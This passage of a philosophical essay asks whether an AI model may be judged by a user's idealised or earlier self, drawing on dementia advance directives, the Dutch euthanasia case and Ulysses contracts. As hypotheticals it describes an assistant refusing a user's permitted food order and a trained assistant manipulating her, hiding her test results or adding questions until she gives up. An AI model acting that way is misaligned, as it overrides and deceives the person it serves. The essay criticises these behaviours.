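Someone worried about survival can reasonably take that attitude. It is a weaker defence against the override objection, because if several equally good procedures produce different verdicts about Alice's dinner, the verdict from the procedure the developer chose isn't simply hers.

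Carlsmith also worries that idealisation makes people too passive about their own values, because they come to treat them as facts to discover about a hypothetical self when some may be matters to decide. If Alice has weighed the enjoyment of food against a somewhat higher risk of illness and chosen the enjoyment, there may be no further fact about what she "really" wants. Yudkowsky's insistence on making his own decisions suggests that he was drawn to a similar view. On this view, people sometimes settle what they value by choosing, and a substitute cannot do that for Alice, however well it predicts her choices.

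### Whether the informed self may speak for the actual one

Suppose every reasonable procedure did lead to the same informed Alice. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that such a person might still lack authority over the actual one, because acquiring all that information could change her character so much that her reactions no longer show what suits the person she was before. After several centuries of thought, the idealised Alice might find food uninteresting and her friends childish. The actual Alice could believe this prediction and still reasonably wonder why it should determine how she spends her evening.

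A common refinement is to ask the informed Alice what she would want for herself if she were about to become the actual Alice again. She then sets her new tastes aside and acts as an adviser. Her own boredom with food no longer matters, because she can see that the actual Alice enjoys it. But more knowledge alone won't make her care about the actual Alice in the right way. If she has come to regard ordinary pleasures as trivial, she may recommend things that would improve the actual Alice by the informed Alice's standards.

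Yudkowsky's distance measure partly addresses this. He would want a comprehensible reason before handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, because otherwise he would lose track of why he cared. He sets a much stricter limit for ordinary friendship. A helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

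This limit creates a difficulty for the defence, because the idealised judge overrides Alice mainly when the claim that it represents her is weakest. If the idealised verdict is close to her actual views, the assistant can explain it and she will agree, so nobody needs to overrule her. If she hears a fair explanation and rejects it, the judge is relying on a more distant extrapolation, which weakens the claim that the verdict is already hers.

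There are exceptions, because Alice might be asleep, in a hurry or too upset to listen, and some explanations take years of training to follow. Yudkowsky also refused to apply the limit to an AI that could grant dangerous wishes. He thought that if Fred angrily ordered a genie to stop warning him and carry out a fatal request, obeying would be morally close to murder. Few people would object to an assistant that refused to help Alice poison herself by accident.

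He gave two reasons for deferring to friends: people extrapolate each other's wishes badly, and they are too fond of interfering for others' good. Neither reason would apply to the perfectly accurate judge we have been assuming. If it still seems wrong for the assistant to refuse the burger after Alice has heard the case for eating less salt, the reason must be that the decision is hers. That seems right to me for dinner but much less clear for the fatal wish, where a mistake would also end her chance to decide anything else.

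### Consent she never gave

A defender can instead argue that the assistant's refusal has Alice's hypothetical consent, because she would have agreed to it if she had been better informed. Hypothetical consent differs from consent she actually gave beforehand and from approval she gives afterward.

Ronald Dworkin rejected the general form of this argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He held that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so it cannot bind anyone as a real one does. If you take your neighbour's car without asking, you don't have his permission, even if he would have given it. His willingness may make him less angry, and it may show that the loan was fair, but any justification then comes from that fairness rather than from the imaginary agreement.

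But what a person would have agreed to sometimes seems to matter a great deal. A surgeon with an unconscious patient ought to care whether this patient would accept a blood transfusion, even if most patients would accept one. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch explains such cases by distinguishing two things people value as autonomy, which he calls sovereignty (having the final say over one's own affairs) and non-alienation (living in accordance with one's deep commitments). Hypothetical consent cannot give anyone sovereignty, because the person has not actually decided anything, but it can matter to non-alienation.

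This gives the idealised judge a limited role. Suppose Alice, a vegetarian for twenty years, orders a soup without realising that it contains beef stock. She hasn't decided to eat beef, and serving it would go against a commitment that matters to her, so the assistant has good reason to hold the order and tell her. But if she has never cared about salt, and would come to care only after long reflection, the prediction that she would want less of it doesn't reflect any commitment she has now.

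Even in the soup case, the assistant is justified only in pausing if Alice is available to answer. The surgeon relies on a prediction because the patient can't speak, but Alice can reply on her phone. If she says she knows about the stock and wants the soup anyway, her right to decide conflicts with her old commitment, and hypothetical consent bears on only one of them. The assistant may remind her of the twenty years, but it would need a justification other than hypothetical consent to refuse.

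### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments and employers have tried a milder form of idealisation for years. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended arranging choices so that people tend to choose well, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. A canteen can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which is meant to stop designers from imposing their own idea of a good life.

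The phrase leaves open which judgment counts. If Alice takes cake when it comes first in the canteen and fruit when fruit comes first, she may be content either way. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that behavioural economists decide which judgment counts by imagining a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological errors distort. The economists then try to recover those preferences by removing the errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology gives little reason to believe in this inner agent. Alice can want whichever food she sees first without making any error in reasoning.

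The criticism applies most strongly where people have no settled preference. Someone who asks a satnav for the quickest route has said what she wants, so a quicker route is better by her own standard, and the designer needs no theory of an inner self to say so. The same is true if Alice has asked for help sticking to a limit on salt. If the designer instead decides that Alice would want a limit if she were rational, that judgment is much less certain.

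People can also refuse a nudge, a protection that the idealised judge need not provide. A developer could use the judge's verdict only to set defaults, so that the assistant orders the low-salt burger but switches to the ordinary one as soon as Alice asks. If the judge were wrong about her idealised wishes, she could then correct the order in a few words. To keep refusal that easy, the developer must also avoid scoring the assistant by how often she ends up with less salt. Otherwise training would reward it for making the ordinary burger harder to ask for, perhaps by adding another question each time she asked until she gave up.

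## Advance directives in dementia: an earlier self against a later one

When someone has advanced dementia, doctors and courts often stop treating her refusals as decisions. Many countries let people prepare for this by writing an advance directive, in which they tell doctors how to treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves. An advance directive gives an earlier self authority over a later one, so it is the closest existing institution to the earlier-self judge.

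### Margo's two kinds of interest

The best-known example is Margo, a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik came to know. Sergeant (2024) recounts in *The problem of value change* that she listened to the same songs over and over and didn't remember her carers' names. She also enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when fully competent, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has an infection her doctors could easily cure.

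Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. One of his arguments concerns what is good for Margo, and it depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in things that matter because of how they feel. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives the example of a casual golfer's round of golf. Critical interests are in what makes a life go well as a whole, such as raising children, and people can be wrong about them. Parents give up sleep, an experiential interest, for their children.

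Margo still has many experiential interests. Dworkin thought that people in her condition could no longer form critical interests, because they had lost the sense of "a whole life, a past joined to a future" (quoted in Hawkins, *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*). But the critical interests Margo formed earlier are still hers, since she is still living the same life. If she believed that years of dementia would spoil that life, curing her infection sets back the interests Dworkin considers more important.

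The argument requires that something can be bad for a person who will never mind it, which is plausible. If a rival destroys a scientist's life's work while she is in a coma, most people would say he has harmed her even if she never wakes. It is harder to accept that this kind of harm outweighs years of enjoyment. Critical interests may matter more in general, but it doesn't follow that every critical interest outweighs any amount of pleasure. Much depends on how strongly the earlier Margo felt and how good her life is now, and her directive is evidence only of how strongly she felt.

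### Precedent autonomy

Dworkin's other argument concerns Margo's right to decide, and he had already set it out in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). He asks why anyone should respect a choice that seems bad for the person making it. On what he calls the evidentiary view, the reason is that people usually know their own interests best. He rejects this because we also let people act against their own view of what is good for them, as when a smoker who wishes she didn't smoke lights another cigarette. On the integrity view, which he prefers, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own character and convictions. They may use this freedom badly, but they need a general capacity to see their decisions as part of a life they are directing.

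People with serious dementia have lost that capacity, so Dworkin concludes that autonomy gives others no reason to follow their present choices, although carers must still act in their interests. He thinks autonomy does give others reason to follow their past choices, because control over one's whole life includes some control over how it ends. A competent person may therefore decide how others will treat her after she loses the capacity to decide, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy. Her decision holds even if she now wants the opposite, provided she did not change her mind while she was still competent. She must have actually made a decision about circumstances like her present ones, so a prediction of what she would have chosen does not count.

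He tests the idea with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. The Witness then has an accident and needs blood to survive.

| What the patient does | What Dworkin thinks doctors should do | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pleads for blood while competent | Give it | The plea is a new decision, which cancels the old one |
| Pleads for blood while competent, though everyone expects him to be appalled tomorrow | Give it | He is still in charge of his life |
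| Demands blood while deranged by the accident, and will be appalled when he recovers | Withhold it | He never changed his mind while able to do so |

Dworkin uses the middle case to argue that predicted regret is not what justifies withholding blood from the deranged man. If it were, doctors should also withhold blood from the competent man. But someone could hold that future regret matters only when the patient is not competent to decide now. The deranged man will recover and have to live with what the doctors did, whereas Margo will never recover and so can't come to regret her treatment. Someone who holds this view could therefore withhold the transfusion and still cure Margo's infection.

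Dworkin admitted that his view had "austere consequences". It implies that autonomy requires doctors to let a patient with dementia die, even if he pleads to live, because of a document he signed years earlier. Dworkin allowed that doctors might be unable to do this, or might have other good reasons to save the patient, but insisted that saving him would violate his autonomy. Dworkin also assumed that the patient is still the same person who signed the document. If dementia replaces one person with another, he wrote, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

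### Dresser and Jaworska

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Following the directive would give Margo nothing she cares about and would end a life she enjoys. Dresser also objected that people are bad at predicting what dementia will be like. Doctors have to explain a treatment before a patient accepts or refuses it, but someone can sign a directive about dementia with very little understanding of the condition.

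How much poor foresight undermines a directive depends on the person's reason for writing it. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, she was wrong about the facts, much like Fred when he asked for the box without the diamond, and her happiness removes the reason for the refusal. But if she wrote that she didn't want her life to end this way however contented she became, her happiness doesn't show that she made a mistake. Dworkin accepted that people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered, which is one reason he did not base precedent autonomy on the evidentiary view.

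Dresser appeals to patients' present interests, but if only those counted, carers could serve beef to a lifelong vegetarian who had forgotten her principles and liked the taste. Many people would be uneasy about that. Dresser's view can accommodate this unease because she claims that doctors should *sometimes* disregard directives. The vegetarian loses very little if her carers respect her old commitment, whereas Margo would lose her life if doctors followed her directive.

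In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's description of the patients. She argues that some people with dementia can still form critical interests and have the capacity for autonomy. On her account, this capacity requires being able to value things, which is more than wanting them. People who value something think it would be a mistake or a loss to stop caring about it, and they don't need a view of their life as a whole to think this. One of her examples, which Sergeant retells, is a patient who wanted to volunteer for research because she thought she should help other people, even though she didn't know what day it was, couldn't remember anything new and got lost on the way to the bathroom.

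The example is convincing because the woman gave a moral reason for her choice, and it would be strange to call it a mere craving. It is less clear how far the argument applies to Margo. Sergeant thinks Margo can also count as valuing the parts of life she enjoys, because she regularly pursues them and treats them as important. But a cat also regularly pursues things it enjoys, such as a warm place to sit. If pursuing something is enough, valuing differs little from wanting, and Jaworska's argument depends on that difference. The argument also works best for moderate dementia, while the conflict with a directive often comes later.

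Karin Jongsma argues that patients lose their old values to the disease instead of choosing new ones, so the values that remain shouldn't take priority. Sergeant replies with the case of Carl, who cared for his grandmother until she no longer recognised him. Carl tells his doctor that he wouldn't want life-extending care if he reached that stage. A car crash then destroys his memory of her illness, and he no longer thinks that recognising his family should decide the matter. When his doctor reminds him of his earlier wishes, he confirms the change. He didn't choose to forget, yet it seems obvious that the doctor should follow his new preference.

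Carl's case shows that a change of values can have authority even if the person did not choose it. However, Carl is still competent after the crash, so Dworkin would also follow his new preference. To extend the conclusion to dementia, Sergeant argues that autonomy comes in degrees and that people lose it gradually. He proposes that relatives or other substitute decision-makers work out what the patient would choose now, with her present values, if she had the capacity to decide. This gives a patient who is losing autonomy more of a say than Dworkin does, but relatives may find it hard to tell her remaining values from passing moods.

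### The Dutch coffee case

Dutch law allows a doctor to perform euthanasia if she meets several requirements of due care. It also allows a written request to replace a spoken one when the patient can no longer express her will. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor relied on such a request to end the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. The Dutch health and justice ministers described the case in *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2020), a letter to parliament.

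The woman wrote her euthanasia request soon after her diagnosis and later revised it. She discussed it repeatedly with her general practitioner and a geriatrician, who considered her competent at the time. Slides by the legal scholar Esther Pans (2022) include part of the 2012 version, in which the woman asked for euthanasia when she was "still somewhat" competent and could no longer manage at home with her husband. She also wrote that she didn't want to go into a nursing home. By the time she entered one, she was no longer competent to ask for euthanasia herself.

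In the home she was confused, angry and frightened, cried a lot and wandered at night. She often said that she wanted to die, but at other times she said that euthanasia was going too far and that she didn't want to die yet. The doctor observed her over a long period and spoke to her family, the nurses and two independent doctors. The doctor didn't tell the woman when or how the euthanasia would happen, because she didn't want to agitate her and thought the woman could no longer say whether she wanted it. She put a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman pulled back when the doctor inserted a drip, and tried to sit up while the doctor was giving the lethal drugs. Her family laid her back down, somebody held her, and the doctor continued.

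Four bodies assessed what the doctor had done.

| Body | Was the written request clear enough? | What should the doctor have done? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional review committee | No, she might have meant to ask for euthanasia herself when the time came | Not sedated her secretly, and stopped when she reacted | The doctor had not acted with due care |
| Central disciplinary tribunal | No, it did not settle when she wanted to die | At least tried to discuss the plan with her, though the movements need not have been resistance | A warning |
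| District court | Yes, on the other reading it would have had no effect | Nothing different, since the law did not require her to check the woman's current wish | No punishment |
| Supreme Court | Doctors may interpret the wording in the light of other evidence | Nothing different, as far as the criminal law was concerned | Upheld the district court and set aside the tribunal's decision |

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on 21 April 2020 in a procedure that clarifies the law without affecting the parties. The lower decisions continued to apply to them, so the doctor formally kept her warning (*Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, Supreme Court notice, 2020).

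The Dutch Supreme Court (2020), summarizing its criminal ruling, held that the patient must have specifically requested euthanasia for a situation in which advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. She must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. The ministers stress that she must actually be suffering at the time, and that her earlier prediction of suffering is not enough. The doctor has reason to consult two independent colleagues rather than one, and may give a sedative beforehand if the patient might behave unpredictably.

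The patient's present words and behaviour can still prevent euthanasia. According to the ministers, a doctor may not proceed if her behaviour shows that she no longer wants what she wrote. But they treat an incompetent patient's words as evidence that she isn't in the situation she described or isn't suffering unbearably, rather than as a withdrawal of the request. Under the law, as in Dworkin's view, she therefore cannot make a new decision, but her present condition carries much more weight than he gives it. A contented patient like Margo could not lawfully receive euthanasia in the Netherlands, whatever she had written, although Dworkin's Margo refused treatment, which is a different legal question. A doctor may also decline any request, so a directive cannot compel euthanasia.

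This is a sensible compromise because it requires support from both the earlier request and the later patient's condition. It didn't remove the conflict in the actual case, since the woman was suffering but sometimes said "not yet". *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some claim to present autonomy because of the sense of liberty it gives them. On that view, being held down matters even if the patient can't revoke her earlier request. Secretly sedating her is harder to defend than relying on her written request, because it removed a chance to see how she would respond.

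The case also shows how much an accurate judge would have to know. The official bodies disagreed about what the woman meant, even though she had written down her wishes, revised them and discussed them with two doctors.

The rulings changed official guidance more than the law. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie (the regional euthanasia review committees) wrote in *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert to their guide for doctors, that a doctor may treat the written statement as the required request once the patient can no longer express her will. NRC reported in *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020) that the committees had announced in November that such statements would remain valid even in deep dementia. The ministers thought the rulings confirmed existing law and saw no need to change government policy. They added that prosecutors would normally no longer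 bring charges when the only dispute was how carefully the doctor had carried out the procedure. Cases like this were rare, with about two a year since 2012 and two of the 6,361 reported in 2019.

### How stable are treatment preferences?

Precedent autonomy requires that the patient did not change her mind while still competent. A directive signed years earlier is poor evidence of that if people often change their minds about treatment. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 long-term studies. In 17 of the 24 that reported enough data to calculate stability, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults who weren't seriously ill, and more stable among people who had planned their care in advance. People changed their minds less often about refusing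 treatments than about accepting them.

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems to contradict this. It covered 25 studies published after 2014, with 5,711 patients in total. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. These changes often accompanied changes in health, mood and understanding of the illness, and the review found no clear evidence that advance planning prevented them.

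Much of the disagreement may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues classed patients as unstable if they changed even once during a study, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Patients who are asked more often have more chances to change. If 10% of people change their answer between one interview and the next, independently each time, 47% will have changed at least once by the seventh interview. Among the 15 better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional assessment, although the reviewers call this analysis exploratory. Some of these changes may be the kind of inconsistency Keswani and colleagues found in the kidney experiment, where people gave different answers to the same question within days.

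The evidence in both reviews mostly concerns patients who could still answer questions. It can help show whether a directive represents the patient's last competent view, but not what people with advanced dementia would want. It suggests giving more weight to a refusal repeated over several years than to a form signed once. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on wishes recorded beforehand. That is good advice for someone with heart failure, but a patient like Margo can no longer take part in the decision in the same way.

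### Why Alice is not Margo

Dworkin's principle of precedent autonomy does not help a developer who wants to score an assistant by January Alice, because it supports following her December view. Dworkin lets Margo's earlier self bind her only because she has since lost the capacity to direct her life. December Alice still has that capacity and has changed her mind about food. In his terms, she is like the Jehovah's Witness who pleads for blood while competent. Dworkin would respect that plea even if everyone expected the man to regret it the next day.

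The developer could cite Dworkin's tentative remark that choices radically at odds with a person's former values might show that he has lost the capacity for autonomy. But Dworkin was writing about people with dementia. Applied to anyone else, this test would wrongly count many competent adults as incapable, because they too lose their faith, leave their marriages and give up careers they once lived for. If a large change of values counted as incapacity, people would lose the right to change their minds in important ways.

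The distinction between critical and experiential interests doesn't help the developer either. December Alice can still reconsider what makes her life go well, although January Alice may have regarded her health as a critical interest and a burger is a minor pleasure. Dworkin also thinks competent people may act even against interests they acknowledge.

The assistant's influence is a better reason for doubt. Carl's values changed because of an accident that nobody arranged for that purpose, whereas training rewarded Alice's assistant for making her easier to please. Dworkin himself says that competent people are free to make poor investments only if others don't deceive them or withhold information. If the assistant hid Alice's test results, her December choice is defective. But she can still understand the results once someone shows them to her, and then choose again. Margo's doctors can't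 repair her decision that way, which is why they need to consider the directive.

January Alice's preferences would usually fail Dworkin's other condition as well. A model of what she liked in January isn't her decision about what should happen if she later disagreed. Her instruction to refuse future requests for unhealthy food is closer to such a decision, but under his principle she can cancel it by competently changing her mind. It could still bind her only because she agreed to be bound, as people with a recurring illness sometimes do in directives for their next episode.

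## Self-binding directives: consent to being overruled

A self-binding directive is a document in which someone with a recurring mental illness agrees, while well, to treatment they expect to refuse when they are next ill. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song and survive, and told them to ignore any later order to release him. These directives are the best real test of the reply that a person has consented to be overruled, because the consent is actual and given beforehand, unlike the hypothetical consent that supports an idealised judge.

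Self-binding directives suit bipolar disorder particularly well. People with it have episodes of mania, with high energy and often reckless confidence, and episodes of depression. In a severe episode they may lose the capacity to decide about treatment, but they usually regain it as they recover. Suppose Nadia has had two manic episodes. Both began with several nights without sleep, and in both she refused medication and spent her savings. She now wants her doctors to treat her the next time she stops sleeping, whatever she says then.

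### How the law binds a patient

The Netherlands is one of the few countries whose law provides for self-binding directives. According to its preamble in Staatsblad (2006), the Dutch official gazette, the original statute was meant to let hospitals treat unwilling patients who had declared themselves willing while competent. The provisions took effect in 2008 and have been part of a broader law on compulsory mental health care since 2020.

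A text of that law from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publication service, sets out the procedure. Nadia, who must be at least 16, writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. The directive describes the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory treatment, what the treatment may include, how long it may last, when it must stop, and how long the directive itself is valid. An independent doctor or another approved expert assesses whether she can reasonably weigh her own interests. Nadia, her clinician and the institution's medical director then sign the directive.

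When Nadia next stops sleeping, her clinician still needs a judge's permission to treat her against her will. Mania can develop in days, but getting permission can take more than four weeks, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of three countries. The *Memorie van toelichting* (internetconsultatie.nl), the explanatory memorandum to a proposed amendment, describes a shorter procedure. An independent psychiatrist would check whether the circumstances in the directive had arisen, and a judge would rule within three working days of the application. If Nadia objected but could not reasonably weigh her interests at the time, the directive would normally prevail.

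Besides pointing to Nadia's consent, the clinician would have to justify the treatment by showing that her illness threatened serious harm and that no voluntary or milder treatment would work. If she were still competent, her refusal would usually stand, because clinicians must respect a competent patient's wishes unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others (Nauta and Meynen 2025, *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*).

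Dutch law also supports earlier wishes unevenly. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes that a patient can refuse treatment in an ordinary advance directive, but doctors can override it if she meets the criteria for compulsory care. Nadia's earlier wishes therefore have more force when she asks for treatment than when she refuses it. Concern for her safety explains this difference better than respect for precedent autonomy does.

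England and Wales have gone less far. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025 according to Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*, introduces advance choice documents. *Help and information for patients*, the relevant part of the Act, defines these as written statements of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric care. They apply only if the person lacks capacity when the matter arises. NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, says clinicians will have to "have regard" to such a document and give a reason for not following it. Nadia could therefore use one to ask for early treatment, but she could not oblige her doctors to provide it.

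She would not have a statutory right to make one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists (2026), in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, notes that health bodies must instead arrange for people at risk of detention to learn about the option. These provisions had no start date when the Act passed. In its guide *The Mental Health Act 2025*, the law firm Hempsons expected most of the changes to take about two years and mentioned a suggestion that full implementation could take up to ten.

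### What people with bipolar disorder think

In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question asked whether others should respect a person's care plan even if that person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) studied the 565 who gave a usable explanation. Support was higher in this group, at 82%, partly because neutral respondents were the least likely to explain their answers.

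Respondents could give several reasons.

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Neutral (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Directives bring practical benefits, such as lower risk | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Directives are hard to write or apply properly | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| My thinking can still be valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Directives threaten rights or self-respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

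One supporter, who already gave staff permission to detain her, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." An opponent enjoyed mania, got important things done during it, and did not consider it destructive, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Others worried that they might change their views and not update the document, or that relatives might control what went into it.

The survey is good evidence that many people want this option, but poor evidence of how many. Only 5.6% of the mailing list responded, including carers, and the respondents were mostly well-educated white British women. The question opened by saying that some people thought self-binding was a good idea, and it didn't mention force, so someone could agree without imagining nurses holding them down. Still, a third of respondents had been detained, including 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents, so many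 knew what compulsory treatment involves. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, also linked interest in self-binding to experience of compulsory treatment and to trust in mental health services.

Gergel and colleagues argue that these answers challenge the United Nations committee on disability rights, which wants to abolish both capacity assessments and involuntary treatment. The committee also supports people's right to plan ahead, and it is hard to hold both positions when someone plans ahead by requesting involuntary treatment.

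### What happens when people use them

Much less evidence comes from actual use. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews in the Netherlands with seven people who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. The study included so few patients partly because hardly anyone in the country completes a directive.

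Most interviewees thought the directives increased patients' autonomy. Some said a directive made force less likely, because a clinician could remind a patient what she had wanted and persuade her to accept help. A psychologist said one patient's hospital stay could be twice as long when her medication started late. Another patient revised her directive after each episode, once she had learned which drugs she preferred.

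The problems were mostly practical. One man's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and he admitted it was hard to tell when excitement was turning into mania. Another patient's sister warned the clinical team that the patient was becoming ill, but staff had seen her the day before and noticed nothing. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Staff on one hospital ward did not learn for a week that a patient had asked for immediate medication.

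van Melle and colleagues caution that people who choose to have a directive, and clinicians who help to write one, are likely to approve of them. Three of the seven patients also worked for mental health institutions. The interviews therefore can't show how most people feel after a doctor has used a directive against them. Gergel and colleagues cite a few studies in which a substantial proportion of patients later considered their involuntary treatment justified, but those studies concern such treatment in general.

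Approval after treatment also has the same problem as Alice's approval in December, since the treatment may have produced it. Nadia's case is stronger because she also approves before treatment, when the treatment cannot have influenced her. If she gives the same verdict afterwards, there is less reason to suspect that the treatment produced it.

### The nineteenth-century Russian

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard her husband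 as a corrupted later self. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

Like Nadia, the Russian makes a considered decision, predicts that he will want to reverse it, and appoints somebody to refuse him. Yet many people who would treat Nadia are unsure what his wife should do. Foresight can't explain the difference, because the Russian predicted his change of mind correctly.

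The most obvious difference is capacity. The middle-aged Russian can understand the document, consider the peasants' situation and give reasons for keeping the land. Changing the cases supports this explanation. If a brain tumour had made him forget what the document was for, most people would probably side with his wife. If Nadia were merely cheerful and could discuss her treatment sensibly, most people would want her doctors to listen. Her fellow patients seem to agree, since nearly all the supporters in the survey cited distorted thinking. Some scholars have proposed directives that would apply regardless of capacity, but most respondents assumed that a patient would have to lose capacity first.

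Another difference is that treatment aims to restore Nadia's ability to decide, and if it works, she can revoke the directive. The wife's refusal doesn't restore anything the Russian has lost, except perhaps his ideals, which he no longer wants.

The Russian anticipates this by claiming that the later man will not be him. Parfit found it understandable that the wife might feel committed to the young man, who is no longer there to release her from her promise. But if the middle-aged man is somebody else, it is unclear what right the young man had to dispose of his property. If he is the same person, she made the promise to him, and he can normally release her from it. Some survey respondents also described themselves as different people when ill, but Nadia's directive doesn't depend on that description, because her incapacity is enough.

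Sane people do bind their later selves. If the Russian had already owned the land and given it away, hardly anyone would think he could take it back after becoming a conservative. A borrower has to repay a mortgage even if she now regrets buying the house. But in these cases someone else has acquired a right or relied on the agreement. The peasants might have such a claim if they knew about the document and had planned their lives around it. Nobody has a comparable claim on Alice's dinner, so she can change her mind about it without anyone else's permission.

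### When consent could bind

These cases suggest five conditions for consent to bind a later self who objects.

The person must understand what she is agreeing to, including that she may hate it at the time. Nadia can draw on two earlier episodes, and an independent expert assesses her capacity. The agreement must also specify a trigger, because a clause that applied whenever she disagreed with her earlier self would override good changes of mind as well as bad ones. It needs a limited term because her reasons for signing may lapse, for example if a better drug appears. She must be able to revoke it while she is competent, or it would bind her when her decisions deserve respect. Finally, someone other than the party that gains power must decide whether the trigger has occurred.

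Now suppose that Alice agrees in January to let a developer score her assistant by her present self for the next five years.

| Condition | Nadia's directive | The Russian's document | Alice's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She has been through it before | He foresees the change | She has never lived with such an assistant |
| Specified trigger | The circumstances she described | Any change of mind | None, since the judge scores from the first day |
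| Limited term | Limits on both the treatment and the document | None | Five years without a break |
| Revocation | By the procedure she used to sign it | Only if his wife breaks her promise | None, unless the developer adds it |
| Who decides | An independent psychiatrist and a judge | His wife | Nobody, since there is no trigger |

Alice's agreement barely meets one of the conditions and fails the others. Comparing it with a directive also shows that its five-year limit is much more demanding than it looks. If Nadia has two episodes in five years and her doctors treat her for six weeks each time, they overrule her for 12 of the 260 weeks. The January judge would overrule Alice in any of the 260 weeks in which she had changed her mind.

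The developer could help Alice understand the agreement by describing possible future disagreements and asking her about each one. For example, it could ask whether she would still want the assistant to lose points for ordering her a burger if, in three years' time, she had read new medical research and wanted one. If she says no, her consent does not cover that case. A trial month would also help, though it might be too short for her views to change.

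A suitable trigger would have to describe how Alice's views changed, not just that they did. For example, the January judge might take over only after a reviewer found that the assistant had hidden information from her or had kept pressing her after she asked it to stop. Until then, her current views would set the score. This would let most of her legitimate changes stand, but it would also reward any manipulation the reviewer missed. A developer might reasonably prefer an earlier-self judge that scores from the first day because it does not have this weakness, but it would overrule Alice more often.

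The assistant should not be the reviewer, since it would be judging its own conduct. The developer is only a little better, because it earns money from keeping Alice as a customer. An independent reviewer could hear from someone who knows her well, as the Dutch clinicians should have listened to their patient's sister. Scholten and colleagues report concern that relatives or professionals may pressure patients who are writing directives, and suggest including a trusted or neutral person. Alice would need similar help in January, since the developer presumably writes the form.

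### People expect to stay much as they are

One objection is that Alice cannot give informed consent for five years because she will underestimate how much she is going to change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported this tendency in *The End of History Illusion* (2013). They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, or how much they expected them to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported for the past one. In another test, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see now the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

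Critics have questioned how much of this gap comes from people mispredicting their future. The study compares different people, and the older group may exaggerate how much they have changed. People may also predict little change because they don't know which way they will change, even if they expect to change somehow. Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed the memory problem by checking their personality results against a separate survey that measured the same adults about ten years apart. That check doesn't cover values and tastes, which matter more for Alice.

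Even if the illusion is as large as claimed, it counts against long agreements more than against consent itself. A developer could tell Alice about the finding, shorten the term to six months and ask her to renew, so that she would have much less to predict. Nadia is also better placed than someone guessing their tastes ten years ahead, because she expects something that has already happened to her to happen again. The objection defeats Alice's five-year agreement as it stands, though the Russian's case shows that accurate prediction would not have been enough to save it.

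### Consent that leaves less to decide later

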